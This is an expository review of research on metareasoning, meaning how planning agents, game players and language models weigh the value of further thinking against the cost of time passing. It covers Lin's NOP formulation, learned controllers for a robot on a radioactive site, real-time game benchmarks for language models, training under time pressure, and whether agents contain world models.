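*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) uses a drone as an example. While the drone thinks, it must either use energy to hold its position or let gravity and wind move it. Lin therefore gives the agent an action called NOP, short for "no operation", and lets it plan only while it takes that action. Depending on the problem, NOP might leave the agent where it is or let a tidal wave carry it somewhere else.

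The object-level problem is a Markov decision process in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. NOP is an action like the others, so it also has a cost and transition probabilities. In the metalevel problem, a state combines the state of the world with everything the planner has computed so far. At each step, the agent either takes the action given by its current plan or takes NOP and runs the planner longer.

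The value of computation (VOC) is then

VOC = Q(act) − Q(NOP)

where each Q is the expected total cost of reaching the goal after that choice. The agent should think when the difference is positive.

This formula has no separate term for time, but rearranging it reveals one. Suppose the agent will think for only one more step. Let V(s) be the expected cost of reaching the goal from state s with the current plan, and V′(s) the expected cost with the improved plan. Then

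VOC = [V(s) − V′(s)] − [C(s, NOP) + Σ T(s, NOP, s′) V′(s′) − V′(s)]

The first bracket is the benefit of the better plan, measured from the agent's current position. The second is the time cost, which consists of the harm from waiting and the average harm from ending up somewhere else.

Suppose the drone's current plan needs 40 units of energy, and one more step of thinking would find a plan that needs only 34 from the same place. If hovering while it thinks uses 2 units, the time cost is 2 and the drone should think. Drifting would save those 2 units, but suppose the wind has a 50% chance of carrying the drone to a spot from which even the better plan needs 50. The better plan would then need 42 units on average, so the time cost of drifting is 8. That is more than the 6 units the better plan saves, so the drone should act at once rather than think while drifting.

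The 8 follows from the plans and from C and T, which the drone's planner already needs to find a way to the goal, so it doesn't have to be added to the problem separately. It is in units of energy, like everything else in the problem. The constant cost per simulation in the model of Hay and colleagues corresponds to the special case in which NOP costs the same everywhere and never changes the state of the world.

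Lin proves that solving the metalevel problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end, but setting up the problem may itself require running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose. The agent would also have to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, then how much time to spend on that decision, and so on without limit. Lin therefore uses a quick myopic rule that predicts the benefit of the next step of thinking from how much the last step changed the planner's estimates.

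In tests on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the rule worked well when only the cost of thinking varied. In one problem, a step of thinking cost 100 in the starting cell and 10 in every other cell. The controller soon left the starting cell and did its thinking elsewhere, while a program that could think only at the start did very badly.

The rule did worse when the wind moved the agent while it thought. The explicit penalty was only 1 per step, but the wind blew away from the goal almost everywhere. Thinking for one to three steps and then moving was close to the best policy. The controller often did well too, but sometimes the wind carried the agent into an unfamiliar cell. The controller had no record there of how fast the planner's estimates were changing, so it had to think again, and the wind carried the agent further. When Lin turned the wind along the northern edge towards the goal, the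 controller could recover from such mistakes and did much better.

### A robot that plans where the radiation is low

*Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot that crosses a radioactive site. The robot absorbs radiation both while moving and while planning. In the metalevel decision process, planning in state s has cost C(s, nop), and the robot's next state is drawn from T(s, nop, s′). Acting has the cost and effects of the action that the current plan specifies. The controller can also change a planner setting that trades plan quality against planning speed.

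Solving this process separately for every site would take far too long, so Budd and colleagues train a controller on many sites in advance. Its inputs are the robot's state, a summary of the planner's progress and a short description of the site. In each training episode, a program generates a new map, the controller repeatedly chooses between planning and acting, and the robot receives the resulting exposure. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a neural network that estimates the total future exposure from each choice. Training used 10,000 maps, and the tests used 1,000 new ones. The trained network runs very quickly, so deciding how long to plan adds little time.

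The test maps had random obstacles and radiation levels, with the goal on the far side. A move could fail, with a probability that rose from 0 in the safest cells to 0.75 in the most radioactive. Budd and colleagues divided the robot's total exposure by the expected exposure of a robot that already had the best plan. No controller can average less than 1, because planning always adds some exposure, so they compared controllers by the excess above 1.

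Lin's controller had 2.4 times the excess cost of the new one, and a learned controller that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times the new one's excess cost. For example, if the new controller averaged 1.20, the other two would average 1.48 and 1.58.

Lin's controller accounts for the radiation in the robot's current cell, but not for the chance to plan somewhere safer. Suppose the robot absorbs 5 units of radiation per step of planning in its current cell, and 1 unit per step in a cell three moves ahead that every sensible route passes through. Four steps of planning would reduce its exposure on the rest of the trip by 30 units, for a net reduction of 10 if it plans now and 26 if it waits. If each step provides 7.5 units of that reduction, a myopic controller will start planning at once, because the first step saves more than the 5 units it adds.

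Here the myopic rule leads to too much thinking. Hay and colleagues proved that this never happens in their model, but stopping is final there, whereas a robot that stops planning and moves on can plan again later.

In one test run, the new controller planned for four steps at the start, then moved to an area of low radiation before planning for longer. It planned only once more during the rest of an 80-step trip. Removing its control over the planner's setting made almost no difference on these maps, so most of its advantage came from looking ahead.

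The controller still can't direct the robot to a better place for planning. If a shielded corner lies slightly off the path, planning there might greatly reduce the robot's exposure, but the planner doesn't count that benefit when it chooses a route. Budd and colleagues suggest that combining the controller and the planner more closely could solve this, though the resulting method would work with fewer planners.

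### When the current price is enough

Budd and colleagues also tested their controller on a racetrack with two finish lines. An obstacle might block the nearer one, and the agent could find out only by getting there. Planning the longer route in advance is wasted if the way is clear. The new controller did much of its planning after meeting the obstacle. On average, Lin's controller had 37% more excess cost than the new one, and the controller that planned only at the start had 30% more.

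In both settings, the new controller's inputs included the planner's estimate of Q(s, nop), the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent stands by for one step. Budd and colleagues then trained a version that received only the immediate cost of that step, C(s, nop). The average excess cost rose by 10% on the racetrack but did not change significantly on the radioactive sites.

The robot on the radioactive site stays in the same cell while it plans, so

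Q(s, nop) = C(s, nop) + V(s)

where V(s) is the planner's estimate of the cost from the current state. The controller receives V(s) anyway, so it can work out Q(s, nop) from the immediate cost. On the racetrack, however, the agent may keep rolling while it plans. The last term then has to be the average value of V over the places where it might end up. Suppose the goal is 20 units away by the current plan and standing by costs 1 unit, but the agent will roll to a place that is 35 units from the goal. The true cost of the pause is 16, and the immediate cost of 1 gives no hint of it.

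For a robot that stays put, a radiation meter can measure the cost of another second of planning. But the meter can't show whether the robot should plan here or ten metres further on. Lin's controller takes the current cost into account, yet its excess cost was still 2.4 times that of the new controller. The new controller also received the robot's position and a description of the site, and had learned from 10,000 maps what tends to lie ahead. The current cost alone is enough only if waiting leaves the agent's situation unchanged and thinking will not cost less elsewhere or later.

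The experiment removed one input from the controller but kept the planner's world model. Budd and colleagues assume this model is perfect, and note that metareasoning with an uncertain model is still largely an open problem. An engineer who underestimates the radiation in one corridor would also set the controller's cost of thinking there too low.

### A game player that moves while it searches

An agent can keep acting while it thinks. Muppidi and colleagues, whose controller also allocated thinking time in Hex and Go, tested it in versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep running during a search. The controller chooses how long to search, from one to four frames. Until the search ends, a fast network makes a reflex move in each frame. The search first simulates those reflex moves so that it plans from the position the player will be in when it finishes.

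As in Hex and Go, the controller learned only from the results of games. A longer search still had a disadvantage, because the ghosts in Pac-Man kept moving and the pieces in Tetris kept falling while the controller searched.

| Game | Score with the best fixed search length | Score with the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |

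In Pac-Man, the controller searched for one frame when a ghost was near and for up to four when the nearest ghost was far away. In Tetris, it searched briefly when the board was almost empty and longer when it was crowded. A nearby ghost makes delay more harmful, whereas a crowded board mainly makes careful placement of the next piece more valuable. A rule of always thinking longer in dangerous positions would therefore have suited Tetris but not Pac-Man.

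The planner forecasts the ghosts' movements using a perfect simulator of the game, but the controller's inputs don't include a forecast of them. As with the robot, the object level has a world model, and the controller has learned when it is worth the delay to use that model for longer.

### Language models in games that keep running

A language model that plays a game usually has no simulator to search with, and reasons by writing. Many tests pause the game until the model answers, so the time it spends reasoning doesn't affect the game. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, removed the pause from simulated fires, floods and windstorms in which an agent rescues valuable objects. For every second a model spent thinking, the simulation advanced 30 frames while the agent stood still.

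In the simulated fires, GPT-5 rescued 73% of the total value when the simulation paused while the model was thinking, and 35% when it kept running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 77% to 10%. GPT-3.5, an older and faster model, fell only from 65% to 44%, which was the highest score without the pause among the seven language models tested. A simple set of rules, which took almost no time to run, scored 33% with the pause and 35% without it.

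Zheng and colleagues then built an agent that acts immediately on a stored plan while a language model checks its actions in the background. Across the three hazards, it rescued 44% of the value, compared with 25% for the best language model alone. The program scores how out of date the stored plan is with a weighted sum of four quantities: the time since the plan was made, the agent's movement, changes to the objects and changes in the hazard. It makes a new plan when the score passes a threshold, and the designers choose both the weights and the threshold. Because the score measures only changes that have already happened, it can show when to discard a plan but not how long the agent can safely think about the next one.

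In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measure time in tokens so that the computer's speed doesn't affect the results. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, food appears and disappears. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner who doesn't wait. The game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, and if the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the program makes a default one. The player keeps going in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands idle in Overcooked.

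Wen and colleagues compared three agents. A reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3 to choose a move at every step without long reasoning. A planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then carries out several moves. The third agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 plans continuously, and towards the end of each step V3 reads the latest game state and R1's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. The table shows average scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

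| Tokens per game step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent did best when the game moved slowly but failed at faster speeds because it carried out plans for positions that no longer existed. In one game, it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved forward during the reasoning. The reactive agent always acted on time but often fell into traps that a little planning would have avoided. As the games became harder, with 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Cutting R1 off at a token limit was not a good compromise, as that agent scored 0.01 at medium difficulty.

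AgileThinker doesn't calculate a time cost. The designer sets how many of each step's tokens V3 may use, and the best limit was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. R1 keeps reasoning until it has a plan.

The agents had enough information to work out a deadline in Freeway, because the prompt gives every car's position and speed and the rule for predicting its future position. In one example, the front of a car is 24 cells from the player's column and the car moves four cells per turn, so it arrives in six turns. At 8,000 tokens per turn, a player in that lane has at most 48,000 tokens to choose a move and get out of the way. The rules of the game supply the world model, and the agent only needs to add the number of tokens that pass in each turn.

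Newer models also have trouble using such information. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites, such as winning an auction before it closed. The best model completed 44% of the tasks when they ran in real time.

Tang and colleagues also ran some models with the tasks paused during thinking, and with a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 62% to 70% when the tasks were paused, but lowered it from 44% to 30% on the token clock. In real time, it completed 14% of the tasks with high effort. Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36% on the token clock with more effort, so no single effort level suited every model.

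A language model then classified 2,326 failed real-time runs by their main cause and attributed 19% to the player's failure to fit its reasoning to the time available. In a board game with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but kept checking coordinates for 12.5 seconds. It had the deadline, just as the models on the mathematics exam had the point values, but did not act on it.

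### Training a model under time pressure

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tried to teach this skill to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They used Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road. The game updates after a fixed number of tokens, called the update interval. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the program records a null action and the game continues. The null action resembles Lin's NOP, except that the model takes it by default.

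The training adds three techniques to ordinary reinforcement learning. First, the model practises in games that keep running while it reasons. Second, the program inserts each new state of the game into the model's context as soon as it appears, even mid-reasoning. The model can then revise its choice if a car has moved. Third, the game speeds up during training. The update interval starts at 1,600 tokens and shrinks by the same proportion every 40 steps over 640 training steps. It has to shrink by about a fifth each time to reach 50 tokens.

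Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time and measured the model's reward in the game Snake, where the maximum is 1. The model had trained on three versions of the game but not on a fourth.

| Training | Practised versions: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New version: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
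| In a game that keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| With new states shown during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradually increasing speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practising in a game that kept running made the largest difference. Showing new states during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens. Increasing the speed gradually helped most at 100 and 50 tokens in the practised versions. In the new version at 50 tokens, the second and third techniques together added only 0.08. Each row includes the techniques above it, so the results don't show how well a technique would work without the earlier ones.

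Across Snake and Frogger, shortening the interval from 400 tokens to 50 reduced the fully trained model's reward by 18% in versions it had practised and 31% in new ones. The reward of a model trained in games that pause while it thinks fell by at least 97%. Another model was trained to answer within each interval by having its reasoning cut off, and its reward fell by 43% in practised versions and 54% in new ones.

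The models also failed in different ways. In a new version of Frogger with an interval of 50 tokens, the model trained in a game that waits for each move lost every time by moving too late. The model with the cut-off always moved in time but made a losing move in 76% of games. The fully trained model won 69% of games, lost 19% by moving too late and lost 12% through a bad move. Schneider and colleagues conclude that it had learned to allocate its reasoning. The two kinds of error make this a reasonable inference, but they don't report whether the model reasoned for longer in positions where waiting was safe.

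The training reward does not penalize the model for using tokens, unlike the rewards used to shorten reasoning in models that answer mathematics questions. In the basic version of Frogger, the model earns 1 for reaching the other side and 0 if a car hits the frog. Taking longer can reduce the reward only because a frog that waits in the wrong place gets run over.

### Where the world model goes

The robot's planner starts with a world model that gives the cost of waiting in each cell. Schneider and colleagues give their language model no such cost and no simulator to consult. But training still required a simulator to compute where each car would be after every delay and whether it hit the frog. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their training schedule requires control over the speed of the world, which nobody has outside a simulation.

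Training therefore means the designer doesn't have to write down a time cost. But as with the diagnostic program trained on patient outcomes, the finished model may predict where a car will be after another 100 tokens, or it may only have learned a response, such as answering soon when the car is two cells away.

There is a theoretical argument for the second possibility, which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces back to Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The paper also lists several newer results about learning agents. One of these, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that if an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment.

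An observer can recover that model by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. For example, an agent that must bet on where a car will be after three updates reveals its prediction through its bet. A goal's depth measures how far ahead the agent must plan to achieve it. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), if the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, the limit on the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making the goals four times as deep halves that limit. The paper also extends the proof to less general agents.

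These proofs don't settle the question for the Frogger player. It practised three versions of one game, each with a fixed goal. A player that only has to cross a road may do well with a few rules about nearby cars. The Frogger player also succeeded in a version it hadn't practised, where the frog must cross the road and come back, which is some evidence that it learned something reusable about traffic. But the cars followed the same kind of rules as before, so a learned response to their distance could also have carried over.

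Researchers could also look inside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of having a world model: a weak one, in which an observer can decode the state of the world from the network's activations, and a strong one, in which the model is also coherent. Most evidence for language models supports only the weak sense. A network trained on random games of Othello passed tests of coherence, but one trained on human championship games did not, perhaps because expert players reach only a small part of the positions the rules allow.

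To learn how the Frogger player controls its thinking time, researchers would have to find a forecast in its activations of where the cars will be after a further delay, change that forecast, and check whether the player then reasons for a shorter or longer time. Finding the cars' present positions would show little, because the player needs them to choose a move, and it might use even a forecast of the traffic only for that purpose.

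A simpler test would change the cars' speed without retraining the model. Suppose a car is six cells away and the game updates every 100 tokens. If the car moves one cell per update, the model has 600 tokens before it arrives. If the speed given in the prompt is raised to two cells per update, the model has only 300. As with the drug that slows a disease, only a model that uses a forecast should adjust to the new speed without more training.

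The update interval should matter in the same way. Each training run's schedule ended at a particular interval, so the results at 400 and 50 tokens apparently come from separately trained models. Each could have learned a typical pace for its own game, as human chess players seem to do for different time controls. To adjust to an unfamiliar speed, a single model would have to track how many tokens it writes between game states and estimate how many more it needs. Even a perfect model of the traffic wouldn't provide that estimate, because it depends on the model's own reasoning.

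Some models write out their forecasts. In one Freeway game recorded by Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 works through the rule for where each car will be on later turns, so readers can see its world model in its reasoning. A model can do this with thousands of tokens per turn, but if the game updates every 50 tokens, a forecast that takes 200 tokens to write is four updates old when it is finished. A model that plays well at that speed must either forecast the traffic inside the network or rely on simpler responses.
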